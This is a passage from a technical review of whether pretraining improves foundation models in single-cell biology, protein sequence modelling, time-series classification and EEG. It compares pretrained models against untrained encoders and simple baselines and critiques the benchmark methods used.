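Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues also found that larger models needed fewer labels. They tested models on four tasks about genes, such as recognising which regulatory genes cause disease when a person has too many or too few copies. The 2021 Geneformer, with 10 million weights, needed full fine-tuning to beat conventional classifiers on all four. A model with 104 million weights did so with a few examples, and one with 316 million did so without any fine-tuning. The 2021 model also had less data and a shorter input, but the two larger models trained on the same cells. The largest made one pass over them while the other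 made three, so its advantage over the other is probably due to its size.

Without any labels, the models were less useful. Hou and colleagues tested how well the frozen representations grouped cells of the same type. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard calculation that reduces the most variable genes to 50 numbers, ranked second overall, behind SCimilarity. *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models* similarly found that scGPT and Geneformer on average grouped cell types less well than selecting the most variable genes did.

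At the other extreme, Fischer and colleagues compared classifiers on the scTab collection, with about 15 million labelled cells for training.

| Classifier | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| scGPT, frozen, with a linear classifier | 0.730 |
| scGPT, fine-tuned | 0.749 |
| Linear classifier on gene activity | 0.785 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.813 |
| scTab | 0.830 |

With this many labels, fine-tuned scGPT did worse than a linear classifier, despite being pretrained on tens of millions of cells. Any benefit from pretraining was too small to make up for whatever disadvantage its architecture or training had. The table doesn't include scGPT trained from random weights, so it can't show whether pretraining helped.

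### Whether the benchmarks had reached their ceiling

*Saturation in Single-Cell Foundation Model Benchmarks Signals Identifiability Failure, Not Solved Capability*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, objects that models in this field score similarly because the tests are near their ceiling. Many benchmarks report accuracies above 85% to 95%, and when nearly every answer is right, the few errors are weak evidence of which model is better.

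The paper supports this with a simulation of 13 models and 200 benchmark cells. The model with the best score was truly the best 76% of the time when average accuracy was 50%, and 35% of the time when it was 95%. At 95%, the Fisher information, a measure of how much can be learned about a model's ability from each answer, was 18% of its maximum.

The small test set causes part of this problem. At 95% accuracy, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points with 200 cells and about 0.15 with 20,000, so a larger test set could show differences between models that a small one can't. More cells don't help if the remaining errors come from wrong or ambiguous labels.

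If the scores are flat because they have reached a ceiling, they should be flat only where they are high. The results in this field allow a direct check of this.

| Test | Pretrained models | Simple method | Near the ceiling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell types after full fine-tuning, accuracy | about 98% for most | about 98% (PCA) | Yes |
| Cell types with a frozen encoder, macro-F1 | 0.40 to 0.50 | not compared | No |
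| Regions of brain tissue, agreement with experts from 0 to 1 | 0.29 at best | 0.32 (PCA) | No |
| Response to gene alterations, correlation | 0.10 below the simple method | average of altered cells | No |

The first row, from Hou and colleagues, fits the objection well. Nearly all methods reached 98%, and they made most of their mistakes on the same few cell types, which suggests that these types are hard to separate or inconsistently labelled. We can't tell from this test whether pretraining helped.

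A ceiling on scores does not explain the other rows. On brain tissue, in the benchmark by Hou and colleagues, scores were low and pretraining still gave no advantage, although the models had learned from separate cells and the test used measurements that can mix several cells. In the experiment by Wong and colleagues, the simple average scored at least 0.10 higher than the models with pretrained or random weights, so a ceiling did not cause the lack of difference between them.

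*Towards a knowledge-enhanced single-cell foundation model* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that performance can stop improving with more pretraining data while still well below the best it could reach. The team pretrained a model, scKITE, on increasing shares of 358,134 profiles, each an average over a group of cells. With masked prediction alone, performance levelled off at half of the profiles. Adding two pretraining tasks, predicting a written description of the cells and predicting which groups of genes were active together under a common regulator, raised performance at every data size, by 28.8% on average.

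On five cell-type tests with a frozen encoder, the extra tasks raised the average macro-F1 by 64%, to 0.50, so the model without them scored about 0.30. Plain pretraining therefore stopped improving well below the maximum score. The written descriptions include the cells' identity, so part of the improvement comes from labels rather than better use of unlabelled data. These collections are also very small by the field's standards, and Zhang and colleagues kept the model's size fixed.

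Fischer and colleagues found that scTab and a linear classifier recognised broad families of cells about equally well, but that scTab's advantage grew when the classifiers had to separate closely related subtypes. A comparison of pretraining set sizes that uses only broad cell types could similarly miss a gain.

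## Protein sequences

Protein databases hold hundreds of millions of sequences, about as many as the largest single-cell atlases hold cells. One series of protein models also differs mainly in which year's database each model was trained on. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds, so biologists write it as a string of letters. Protein language models train on these strings, often by masked prediction. Natural selection has removed most sequences that don't work, so a model that predicts natural sequences well may also have learned which changes a protein can tolerate.

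Researchers usually test whether a model can predict how mutations change a protein's function. In a deep mutational scan, a laboratory makes many variants of one protein and measures, for example, how stable each is or how fast cells carrying it grow. ProteinGym collects more than 200 of these experiments. A model needs no labels for this test. It assigns each variant a probability, and the score is the Spearman rank correlation between the probabilities and the measurements, which is about 0 if they are unrelated.

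### Fourteen yearly snapshots of one database

Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson (2025), in *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models*, tested 14 AMPLIFY models on 213 ProteinGym experiments. Each model had about 120 million weights and was trained on a different yearly release of the UniRef100 database, from 2011 to 2024. Without labels, the average correlation between predictions and experimental results rose unevenly with release year, with a drop between 2018 and 2021, and peaked at 0.38.

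UniRef100 merges identical sequences, while UniRef50 groups sequences that are at least 50% identical. The ratio of their entry counts is a rough measure of how varied the database is.

| Release | UniRef100 sequences | UniRef50 groups | Groups per 100 sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 11.7 million | 3.7 million | 31 |
| 2014 | 33.6 million | 9.4 million | 28 |
| 2018 | 133.9 million | 30.1 million | 22 |
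| 2021 | 262.1 million | 49.1 million | 19 |
| 2024 | 390.8 million | 63.8 million | 16 |

Spinner and colleagues write that scores fell from 2018 to 2021 despite an additional billion sequences, but by their own counts UniRef100 grew by 128 million, nearly doubling in size. The number of UniRef50 groups grew by 63%, so the new sequences were not all near-copies of old ones.

The trend depended on the protein. Scores generally improved for proteins with a medium or large number of known relatives and got worse in the 35 experiments on proteins with few. They rose most steadily in the 73 experiments that measured the fitness of a whole organism, and fluctuated in those that measured stability, activity, expression or binding.

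Spinner and colleagues conclude that the models have not reached data saturation, because scores still change depending on which sequences a release adds or removes and follow no clear scaling law. However, the curve would also be uneven if scores had plateaued but were noisy. Each AMPLIFY model comes from a single training run, and chance differences between runs can be large. *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares five copies of another protein model, ESM-1v, that differ only in random seed. For about 10% of ProteinGym proteins, the average log-probability per amino acid differed by more than 0.5 between copies, which means that one copy gave the protein's amino acids probabilities at least 1.6 times as high, on average, as another did.

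The yearly releases also differ in quality. According to the blog review *protein lms* (arogozhnikov, 2026), AMPLIFY's significant improvements coincided with the largest clean-ups of UniProt, the collection behind UniRef. UniProt shrank from 90 million to 60 million entries between 2015 and 2016. A network of 120 million weights may also be too small to use the later releases. Training networks of two sizes on random subsets of one release, with several seeds each, would separate these explanations. Without such runs, the yearly curve is weak evidence for or against saturation.

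### Labels help more, but random splits flatter them

Spinner and colleagues then added labels. They averaged each model's representation of a variant over all positions in the protein and fitted a ridge regression from these averages to part of the measurements from the same experiment. The correlation rose to 0.52 with 10% of the measurements and to about 0.675 with 80%. Without labels, 13 years of new sequences had brought it to no more than 0.38.

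One-hot encoding, which needs no pretraining, represents each position by 20 numbers, with a 1 for the amino acid that is there and 0 for the others. On random splits of the measurements, it beat the pretrained representations until the regression had many labels, which is the reverse of the pattern for images and speech.

The random split partly explains this result because it leaks information. Suppose that nearly every change at position 50 destroys the protein, and that the training data contain five of the 19 possible changes there. In all five, the number for the original amino acid switches from 1 to 0, so the regression learns that losing this amino acid is harmful. It then correctly predicts that most of the other 14 changes are harmful too, without using any general knowledge of proteins.

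Spinner and colleagues removed this shortcut by splitting the data by position, either into five contiguous segments of the protein or into five groups of positions. Positions in the test set never varied in the training set, so the one-hot regression could learn nothing about them, and its correlation fell to about zero. More labels still improved predictions from the pretrained representations on these splits, but the year of pretraining made no consistent difference.

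A random split matches the task of a laboratory that has measured some changes at every position and wants to predict the rest, and one-hot encoding is a good baseline for that purpose. But the 0.52 and 0.675 overstate how well the method would do at positions that nobody has tested.

The pretrained representations may also have performed poorly partly because they came from AMPLIFY. In *Medium-sized protein language models perform well at transfer learning on realistic datasets*, Vieira, Handojo and Wilke (2025) found that small labelled datasets hurt the AMPLIFY models more than other models, and that AMPLIFY did not perform strongly overall. Averaging over positions can also obscure the effect of a single mutation, although Vieira and colleagues found that it worked better than the other methods they tried for compressing representations.

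For one well-studied protein, β-lactamase from the bacterium *E. coli*, more sequences clearly helped. The correlation without labels rose from about 0.25 with the earliest models to more than 0.6 with later ones. A regression trained on one laboratory's measurements and tested on other experiments scored about 0.6 whichever year's model it used, and with a second and third experiment added, it beat every unlabelled score. But the four β-lactamase experiments measured nearly the same mutations, so the regression's training data already included measurements of most test variants. The comparison therefore reflects how well the experiments agree more than how well labels generalise.

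### Which tasks improve with more pretraining

Spinner and colleagues did not include an untrained encoder, so their scores don't show how much pretraining helped. Li, Amini and colleagues (2024) included one in *Feature Reuse and Scaling*. They ran 370 experiments with two families of masked-prediction models, ESM (transformers) and CARP (convolutional networks), fitting small linear models to the frozen representations. They compared the results with those from one-hot encoding, untrained encoders, and encoders with randomly shuffled pretrained weights. Shuffling keeps the overall scale of the weights but destroys what the model learned.

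To test whether better pretraining improved task scores, the researchers varied the network's size, the layer that supplied the representation, and the length of pretraining. Only CARP had public checkpoints from during training, so the comparison of pretraining lengths covers only that family.

| Tasks | Better than an untrained encoder? | Better with longer pretraining? |
|---|---|---|
| Secondary structure, three test sets | Yes | Yes |
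| Location in the cell, heat stability, one virus-shell test, two binding tests | Yes | No |
| One harder virus-shell test, one harder binding test | No | No |

Secondary structure is the local shape of the chain, such as a helix or a strand. Predicting it is the only kind of task on which longer pretraining, larger networks and deeper layers all helped. This makes sense because neighbouring amino acids in a fold constrain one another, and a network must learn these constraints to fill in a hidden amino acid.

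In the middle group, scores typically stopped improving after the first three to five layers, even in networks with more than 30. Li and colleagues infer that these tasks use simple features that a network learns early in pretraining, and that most of the network's weights are useful only for the pretraining task. Higher scores were possible, since fully fine-tuned networks of the same design usually did better and the best known method always did.

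Three of the five tasks in this group improved with larger networks. For two of them, though, larger untrained encoders improved by a similar proportion, so the gain from size came at least partly from having more random features to choose from. If only pretrained networks of different sizes had been compared, this gain would have been attributed to pretraining.

On the harder virus-shell test, which trains on single mutations and tests on variants with several, pretrained encoders beat one-hot encoding but not untrained encoders. On the harder binding test, they did not reliably beat even one-hot encoding. That test had only about 400 training examples, so a small labelled set did not guarantee a gain from pretraining. The variants to predict also carried more mutations than any in the training set.

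Li and colleagues counted a task as improving only if its scores rose with pretraining at a rank correlation above 0.9, a threshold they call arbitrary. They kept the encoders frozen and could not vary the number of pretraining sequences. The AMPLIFY snapshots later made it possible to vary that number.

### A plateau in the pretraining loss

Serrano, Ciudad and Molina (2024), in *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?*, found that the pretraining loss levelled off. They trained networks with 5 million to 650 million weights on 6.5 to 20.8 billion amino acids in a single pass. Every network ended at a loss of about 2.4, compared with 3.0 for guessing evenly among 20 amino acids.

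They then trained a network with 35 million weights for one hour on a single processor. Its perplexity, the exponential of the loss, was 11.43, compared with 10.98 for the 15-billion-weight ESM-2 and 10.81 for the 100-billion-weight xTrimoPGLM. Another group measured the last two figures, so small differences mean little.

Serrano and colleagues fitted power laws for the best way to divide computation between network size and data. With ten times the computation, the best network has about 1.9 times as many weights and trains on 5.1 times as much data. Their fit of the loss itself isn't a usable scaling law, because the constant that represents an amount of data came out negative, which is impossible. In another of their fits, the best network for 10^17 operations has 50 billion weights. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight and token, that is enough computation to train on about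 330,000 amino acids, or roughly 1,000 proteins.

The data range was also narrow. The largest set was only 3.2 times the size of the smallest, and if the loss above its floor fell as a power of dataset size with an exponent of 0.1, that increase would reduce it by just 11%. Profluent's *Introducing ProGen3* (2025) describes a much wider effort. The company fitted scaling laws, then trained a 46-billion-weight model on 1.5 trillion amino acids from a collection of 3.4 billion proteins. This model generated 59% more distinct proteins than the 3-billion-weight one, where proteins counted as distinct only if they were less than about 30% alike.

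### The dispute over a scaling wall

In 2025, Pascal Notin asked in a blog post whether protein models had hit a scaling wall. By arogozhnikov's summary, Notin's answer was yes. Unlabelled mutation prediction stopped improving after about 1 billion weights and declined after 5 billion, in several families of models. Simple methods that combined a protein's 3D structure with an alignment of its relatives did better than models with billions of weights. Hou and colleagues and arogozhnikov describe the same reversal in particular families:

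| Family | Better at mutation prediction | Larger models that did worse |
|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 | 650 million weights | 3 billion and 15 billion |
| xTrimoPGLM | 3 billion | 10 billion and 100 billion |
| ProGen3 | 1 billion and 3 billion | 10 billion and 46 billion |
| ProSST (also uses structure) | about 110 million | all larger versions |

Hou and colleagues attribute the decline to overconfidence. The usual score for a mutation is the logarithm of the ratio of the new amino acid's probability to the original's. A very large model gives the original amino acid a probability close to 1 at nearly every position, so every mutation looks harmful and the model can't rank them well. Very small models also rank mutations poorly, because they give all 20 amino acids similar probabilities and every mutation looks harmless. On the human protein PTEN, ESM-2 with 150 million weights reached correlations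 of 0.55 and 0.46 on two experiments, while the 8-million and 15-billion versions stayed below 0.3 on both.

Across 154 experiments, predictions were best when the model assigned the protein's own amino acids a typical probability of about 0.3. Near that value, ESM-2 models of all sizes did about equally well, but larger models more often assign higher probabilities. The lack of improvement from larger models is therefore partly due to how researchers extract predictions, and a model could capture more information about proteins and still score worse.

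If that is right, tuning on measurements should help large models recover, because their predictions would no longer depend on raw probabilities. The evidence mostly supports this. When Profluent tuned ProGen3 on a limited amount of laboratory data, the 46-billion-parameter model's correlation with measured fitness rose from 0.331 to 0.673, and larger models gained the most. *Aligning Protein Language Models to Stability Preferences using 1M+ Experimental Mutant Effects* reports that, after tuning on more than a million stability measurements, larger ESM-2 models continued to improve at mutation prediction.

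Vieira and colleagues found much smaller benefits from model size. They fine-tuned five ESM-2 models on each of 31 mutation datasets, and performance levelled off at around 650 million weights. With frozen representations, the newer ESM C model with 600 million weights beat the 15-billion-weight ESM-2, and the 6-billion-weight ESM C was only slightly better than the 600-million-weight version. When they reduced three datasets to as few as 100 labels, accuracy fell for every model. Above about 10,000 labels, all but the smallest ESM-2 models and AMPLIFY did about equally well. Vieira and colleagues suggest that the long representations of the largest models need more labels than most experiments provide.

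Newer models have not settled the dispute. *No Generation without Representation* (Eris, 2026) reports a ProteinGym correlation of 0.390 for Proust, a 309-million-weight model, matching models that took 50 to 200 times as much computation. That suggests better design can substitute for scale, but the score is barely above the best AMPLIFY snapshot's 0.38. Ankh3, however, did improve with size. According to arogozhnikov, its 6-billion-weight version was better overall than the 2-billion one, though on tests that make comparison with other models difficult. *Compressing the collective knowledge of ESM into a single protein language model* (2026) disputes that models trained only on sequences are inherently limited, and adapts them for accurate mutation prediction by having them learn from one another.

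Most of this dispute concerns the number of weights, which is weak evidence on whether more sequences would help a model of fixed size. *Data-optimal scaling of paired antibody language models* describes 15 antibody models, one for each combination of five network sizes and three amounts of data. The scaling law fitted to them implies that an antibody model equivalent to the 650-million-weight ESM-2 would need about 5.5 million paired sequences, each giving both chains of one antibody. Data, rather than computation, is the limit here. But three amounts of data are few for estimating an exponent, and a law for antibodies may not hold for proteins in general.

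## Time-series classification with untrained encoders

On a few protein tests, pretrained encoders did no better than encoders left at their random starting weights. Untrained encoders are also hard to beat at classifying time series, sequences of measurements such as motion-sensor readings or the sound of an insect's wings. The task is to assign each whole series to a class, such as walking or running. Random weights do well here partly because a simple classifier can work well with random features.

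### Why random features can work

A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a cut-off. If one class has values near 0 and the other has values near −2 or 2, no single cut-off separates them. Replacing each value x with cos(x) turns 0 into 1 and both −2 and 2 into −0.42, so a cut-off of 0 works. When we don't know which function will help, we can apply thousands of random ones and train the classifier to give the useful ones more weight.

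Rahimi and Recht, in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (2007), made this idea precise. A kernel k(x, y) is a formula for how similar two inputs are. Classifiers that use kernels can learn very complicated boundaries, but they become slow on large datasets because they work with the similarities between all pairs of training examples. Rahimi and Recht replaced the kernel with pairs of features, cos(ω·x) and sin(ω·x), where ω is a random direction from a distribution that depends on the kernel. Multiplying the features of x by those of y and adding gives cos(ω·(x − y)), and the average of this over all directions is exactly k(x, y). With D random directions, the probability that the estimate for a given pair is wrong by more than ε is at most

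2·exp(−Dε²/2).

For 1,000 directions and an error of 0.1, that is 1.3%. A linear classifier on these untrained features therefore behaves much like the kernel classifier. On a dataset of 32,000 examples, the random features gave an error of 14.9% in 9 seconds, and an exact kernel classifier gave 15.1% in 7 minutes.

The features still have to suit the data. On a forest-cover dataset, the cosine features had an error of 11.6%, while random features that sort inputs into grid cells reached 2.2%, as good as the exact method. On the same dataset, doubling the training set cut the grid features' error by up to 40%, so a baseline with random features can improve a lot as labels are added.

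*ROCKET* (Dempster, Petitjean and Webb, 2019) uses random filters to compute features for time series. A filter is a short list of weights that slides along the series. At each position, it multiplies the values it covers by its weights and adds the results. For example, the weights −1, 0 and 1 give a positive output wherever the series is rising. ROCKET draws 10,000 filters with random weights, lengths and spacing between the points they cover, so some respond to fast changes and others to slow ones. For each filter, it records the largest output and the share of outputs that are positive, then fits a linear classifier to the resulting 20,000 numbers per series.

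On 85 datasets, ROCKET ranked slightly ahead of the best earlier methods, though the difference was not significant. It needed less than two hours of computing in total, while a group of trained convolutional networks needed more than six days. Using more than 10,000 filters did not significantly improve the results.

*No Training Required* (Wieting and Kiela, 2019) had earlier tested untrained encoders on sentences. It passed word vectors through random networks to get 4,096 numbers per sentence, and compared these with two trained sentence encoders on ten tasks. InferSent, which had learned from labelled sentence pairs, scored 1.7 points higher on average than the best random network. SkipThought, which had learned without labels to predict neighbouring sentences, scored 0.4 points lower than that network. The word vectors were pretrained, so the comparison measures only what training the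 sentence encoder adds. SkipThought was also at a disadvantage because it used older word vectors.

Training helped more on tests that depend on word order. A classifier trained to detect whether two adjacent words in a sentence had been swapped reached 69.4% accuracy with SkipThought and 62.9% with the best random network, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the ten main tasks could apparently be done well by recognising words, which limited how much training could help.

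### Seven pretrained models and their untrained copies

Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim compared seven published time series models with untrained copies on the UEA archive, a collection of 30 datasets in which each example has several measurement channels. The models come from four families. MOMENT was pretrained by filling in hidden parts of a series, Mantis by contrastive learning, NuTime by self-distillation and UniTS by a mixture of tasks. They kept every encoder frozen and fitted two linear and two nonlinear classifiers to its outputs.

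The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four classifiers and, for the untrained encoders, over five random copies. Some combinations of model and dataset needed too much computation, which left 183 pairs.

| Model | Datasets | Pretrained | Untrained | Gain | Wins, ties, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOMENT-Small | 26 | 70.3 | 68.0 | 2.29 | 21, 1, 4 |
| MOMENT-Base | 26 | 69.8 | 68.4 | 1.43 | 17, 0, 9 |
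| MOMENT-Large | 26 | 70.2 | 68.4 | 1.76 | 16, 0, 10 |
| Mantis | 26 | 72.8 | 70.2 | 2.56 | 18, 1, 7 |
| MantisV2 | 26 | 72.1 | 69.5 | 2.58 | 16, 0, 10 |
| UniTS | 27 | 65.1 | 62.8 | 2.24 | 18, 1, 8 |
| NuTime | 26 | 62.6 | 57.4 | 5.19 | 21, 0, 5 |
| All pairs | 183 | 68.9 | 66.4 | 2.58 | 127, 3, 53 |

The average gain of 2.58 points is small compared with the 14.8 points that Barlow Twins pretraining on 100,000 photographs added to a small image encoder, which scored 24.4% untrained. The weakest model gained the most. Pretrained NuTime still scored lower than untrained Mantis (62.6% against 70.2%, on almost the same datasets), so the choice of architecture mattered more than pretraining.

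Only NuTime's gain is statistically significant after correcting for the higher chance of a false positive when testing seven models. The other six may also have gained, but a real gain of about two points is hard to detect with so few datasets. MOMENT-Small won on 21 of 26 datasets and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.066). Dempster, Webb and colleagues (2026) have since expanded the archive from 30 to 133 datasets, which would make the same comparison more sensitive.

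On the 24 datasets that every method could handle, ROCKET averaged 75.4%. Two other methods without pretraining, Hydra and Quant, averaged 75.2%, and the best pretrained model, Mantis, averaged 73.1%. This comparison slightly favours ROCKET because it used its own classifier, while each pretrained model's score is an average over four classifiers, some of which suited it badly. Pretraining raised Mantis's score by 0.4 points when the classifier was one of the linear ones and by 4.7 points when it was a nonlinear one. Averaged over all seven models, though, the gain was similar for linear and nonlinear classifiers (2.3 and 2.8 points), so pretraining added little information that only nonlinear classifiers could use.

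### Does the gain depend on the number of labels?

Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim did not test this, but they list the accuracy on every dataset. *The UEA multivariate time series classification archive, 2018* (Bagnall, Dau and colleagues, 2018) gives the training set sizes, two of which have since changed, according to *Benchmarking Multivariate Time Series Classification Algorithms* (2020). Combining these sources gives the following gains, in points.

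| Labelled training series | Datasets | Pairs | Average gain | Lowest and highest dataset average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 50 | 5 | 29 | 1.1 | −8.9 and 5.8 |
| 108 to 180 | 9 | 63 | 4.6 | −11.1 and 12.8 |
| 200 to 316 | 8 | 56 | 1.5 | −1.9 and 7.7 |
| 1,422 to 7,494 | 6 | 35 | 1.7 | −0.7 and 6.0 |

The gain from pretraining does not fall steadily as the training set grows. The rank correlation between gain and training-set size is −0.24, which could easily be chance with 28 datasets. AtrialFibrillation and HandMovementDirection pull the averages down, because pretraining made every MOMENT and Mantis model 7 to 25 points worse on them. AtrialFibrillation has only 15 test series, so one prediction changes accuracy by 6.7 points.

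The pattern is clearer when datasets are grouped by labels per class. The average gain is 2.8 points on datasets with fewer than 20 labelled series per class, 4.3 with 20 to 99, and 0.35 with 100 or more. However, four of the nine datasets in the last group are two-class brain-recording tasks on which every model, pretrained or not, scored between 46% and 60%. Without those four, the gain is still small, at about 0.75 points, but this average comes from five datasets that differ in much more than their number of labels.

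Varying the number of labels within one dataset avoids this problem. In *Big Models, Small Gains*, Jain, Kar and colleagues (2026) did this on six larger datasets with two models pretrained to forecast time series, Reverso (2.6 million weights) and Chronos-Bolt (205 million). They fitted a linear classifier to the frozen outputs of each model and of one untrained copy of it, using 1%, 10% or all of the training labels. The table gives the gain in accuracy from pretraining, in percentage points.

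| Dataset | Labels at 1% | Reverso: 1%, 10%, all | Chronos-Bolt: 1%, 10%, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCIActivity (phone motion) | 78 | 10.4, 7.5, 6.0 | 22.9, 8.5, 7.0 |
| WISDM2 (phone motion) | 946 | 6.8, 5.7, 4.8 | 6.9, 4.1, 3.4 |
| CrowdSourced (EEG) | 94 | 3.0, 3.1, 1.6 | 3.9, 2.0, −0.5 |
| InsectSound (wingbeats) | 400 | 2.1, 4.5, 4.4 | 4.8, 6.1, 6.0 |
| FordChallenge (vehicle sensors) | 290 | 1.2, 2.3, not run | 3.1, 4.6, not run |
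| LenDB (seismograms) | 1,000 | 10.5, 10.4, 10.4 | 16.9, 15.2, 15.2 |

With more labels, the gain from pretraining shrank on the two phone-motion datasets, grew on insect sounds and vehicle sensors, and hardly changed on seismograms. The EEG gains are mostly too uncertain to interpret. In a larger comparison of EEG models, *Promises & Perils of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) reports an almost constant gain over untrained copies, 0.063 with 32 labels per class and 0.070 with all labels.

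Apart from the EEG dataset, there is no sign of a crossover, even with 100,000 labelled seismograms, unlike in the experiments where training from scratch caught up. Extra labels can improve the features of a network trained from scratch, but an untrained encoder's features stay random, so extra labels improve only the classifier on top.

The pretrained models beat their untrained copies, but their best frozen representation never beat the best method without pretraining. It did worse in 15 of 17 combinations of dataset and label share and tied in the other two. With 78 labels on UCIActivity, MiniRocket, a faster version of ROCKET, reached 92.2%, while the best pretrained representation reached 75.3%. Part of the reason is that both forecasters rescale every series, which discards its absolute size. Giving the classifier simple statistics about size recovered 6 to 9 points on that dataset.

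### How the classifier receives the features

The measured gain also depends on choices unrelated to pretraining. An encoder produces a list of numbers for each stretch of a series, and the researcher has to combine these lists into one. When Jain and colleagues averaged them, Chronos-Bolt's gain on UCIActivity with 1% of the labels was 22.9 points. When they took the maximum instead, the gain was 12.3 points, mainly because the untrained copy improved from 44.8% to 59.2%.

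The scale of the features can have a similar effect. *What Does Graph Self-Supervision Add to Node Classification?* (2026) examines networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as researchers linked by joint papers. When a linear classifier was trained for only 100 steps, the pretrained encoder beat the untrained one by about 9.6 points. But the untrained encoder's outputs were much smaller, and the classifier had too few steps to adjust to them. Multiplying those outputs by a constant to match the average size of the pretrained ones cut the gain to 1.2 points without changing the pretrained scores. Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim avoided this problem by standardising the features for three of their four classifiers. The fourth, a random forest, isn't sensitive to scale.

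The gain from pretraining varies widely between datasets, even with the same architecture and a consistent procedure. *Self-supervised behavior encoders rarely beat a training-free baseline* (2026) reports that pretraining hBehaveMAE, an encoder for recordings of movement, added 16.2 points over random weights on one benchmark and 4.3 on another. With a classifier that also used the order of events, the gains fell to 13.9 and 2.7.

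### Fine-tuning, forecasting and larger pretraining sets

Pretraining that gives only a small gain with frozen encoders may still give a larger one after fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues tested this for Reverso on three datasets by training the pretrained network and a randomly initialised one with the same recipe.

| Dataset | Labels | Fine-tuned | From scratch | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCIActivity | 1% | 66.9 | 59.2 | 7.7 |
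| UCIActivity | 10% | 84.5 | 80.0 | 4.5 |
| CrowdSourced | 1% | 64.4 | 61.2 | 3.2 |
| CrowdSourced | 10% | 68.9 | 69.9 | −1.0 |
| InsectSound | 1% | 62.0 | 59.0 | 3.0 |
| InsectSound | 10% | 71.7 | 68.0 | 3.7 |

The gains from pretraining are similar in size to those with frozen encoders, and again shrink with more labels on UCIActivity but not on InsectSound. The 10% results come from only two runs each. Both networks used the same learning rates and number of epochs, which may have left the randomly initialised one undertrained. Fine-tuned Reverso did worse than the best method without pretraining in every case.

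Classification results are weak evidence about forecasting, which Reverso and Chronos-Bolt were built for. Information that helps predict the next value of a series may not help tell classes apart. When Jain and colleagues gave Reverso's forecast errors to MiniRocket as an extra input, it performed worse in all 12 settings than when the extra input was the difference between each value and the previous one.

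None of these time series experiments varied the amount of pretraining data, so they can't show whether more would increase the gain. The largest of the three MOMENT models gained less from pretraining than the smallest (1.76 points against 2.29). The kind of data may matter more than the amount. Reverso's pretraining data are mainly records of energy use, traffic, weather, sales, web activity, cloud computing and disease, and include no datasets of human movement or audio.

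## Brain recordings

For photographs, speech and Python code, pretraining helped most when labels were scarce. *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale*, from September 2026, reports the opposite for EEG, with the average gain from pretraining rising from 0.4 points with 2% of the labels to 8.2 points with all of them. A month later, Jeon and colleagues reported that most of the EEG gains they measured were no larger than the variation between runs, and that pretraining had no special advantage with 10% of the labels.

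Researchers cut EEG recordings into windows, usually a few seconds long, and each window counts as one example. In motor imagery tasks, the network must identify which movement a person is imagining, such as clenching the left or right hand. In sleep staging, it assigns parts of a night's recording to stages such as deep sleep. Event-related potentials are brief voltage changes after a stimulus. One of them, the P300, appears about 0.3 seconds after a stimulus the person was waiting for. Clinical tasks include detecting seizures and abnormal recordings.

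### Ten models at six labelled set sizes

The September study introduced EEG-Arena, a benchmark that covers 30 pretrained models and 57 tasks from 23 datasets. For ten of the models, the EEG-Arena team fine-tuned the pretrained network and trained the same architecture from random weights, using 2, 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100% of the labels. They scored two-class tasks by balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class, so guessing gives 50%) and tasks with more classes by macro-F1.

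With 25% or more of the labels, all ten models had a positive average gain. The team suggests that pretraining produces general representations, and that a network needs enough labels to fit them to a particular task. That may be right, but the scores for individual tasks in the appendix point to simpler explanations.

One of these tasks is to detect abnormal slowing of brain activity in TUSL, a dataset of hospital recordings. The table shows the average balanced accuracy of the ten models. It omits the 50% share because some of the scores for that share are incomplete.

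| Share of labels | Test windows implied by the scores | Fine-tuned | From scratch | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| 5% | 12 | 65.0 | 58.0 | 7.0 |
| 10% | 25 | 63.1 | 52.5 | 10.6 |
| 25% | 63 | 60.3 | 52.7 | 7.6 |
| 100% | about 255 | 70.4 | 56.4 | 14.0 |

With 2% of the labels, all 20 networks scored exactly 50% because each put every window in the same class. They were still on the flat first part of the learning curve, so the zero gain is not evidence against pretraining. On EEGMat, a task that separates mental arithmetic from rest, eight of the ten fine-tuned networks also scored exactly 50%, even with 10% of the labels. Part of the rise in the gain therefore occurs simply because the pretrained networks start to learn.

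The numbers of test windows in the table are inferred from the scores. These scores don't fit the team's description of a fixed test set with only the training set cut down. If a network gives every window the same label, its macro-F1 depends only on the class proportions in the test set, so a fixed test set would give the same value at every share. On EEGMat, this value is 44.83% at the 2% share, 44.59% at 5% and 43.45% at 10%. On TUSL, every balanced accuracy at the 2% share matches a test set with three windows of one class and two of the other. The team seems to have cut the whole dataset to the stated share, including the test windows.

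If so, the results with small shares of the labels are very noisy. With 12 test windows, one more correct answer raises balanced accuracy by 7 to 10 points. Averaging over ten models removes only some of this noise, because all ten are tested on the same few windows. The average over all the tasks is steadier, but the 0.4-point gain with 2% of the labels is still weak evidence that pretraining doesn't help small labelled sets.

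### Training from scratch in EEG-Arena

With all the labels, the gain from pretraining depends on how well the networks do when trained from scratch, and several of them learned almost nothing that way. On EEGMat, with every label, REVE-base scored 55.7% and HEAR-large 53.9% from random weights, while their pretrained versions scored 70.5% and 79.6%. EEGConformer, a network designed for supervised training on EEG, reached 65.5% from random weights, so a shortage of labels can't be the only reason the other two scored so low. Either their architectures are hard to train from scratch, or the training settings didn't suit random weights.

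The appendix of *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* covers the datasets, models, preprocessing and scores, but has no section on learning rates, numbers of epochs or seeds. The main text describes the optimisation procedures only as unified. If this means that both networks were trained with the same learning rate, the randomly initialised copies may have been undertrained, which would inflate the gain from pretraining.

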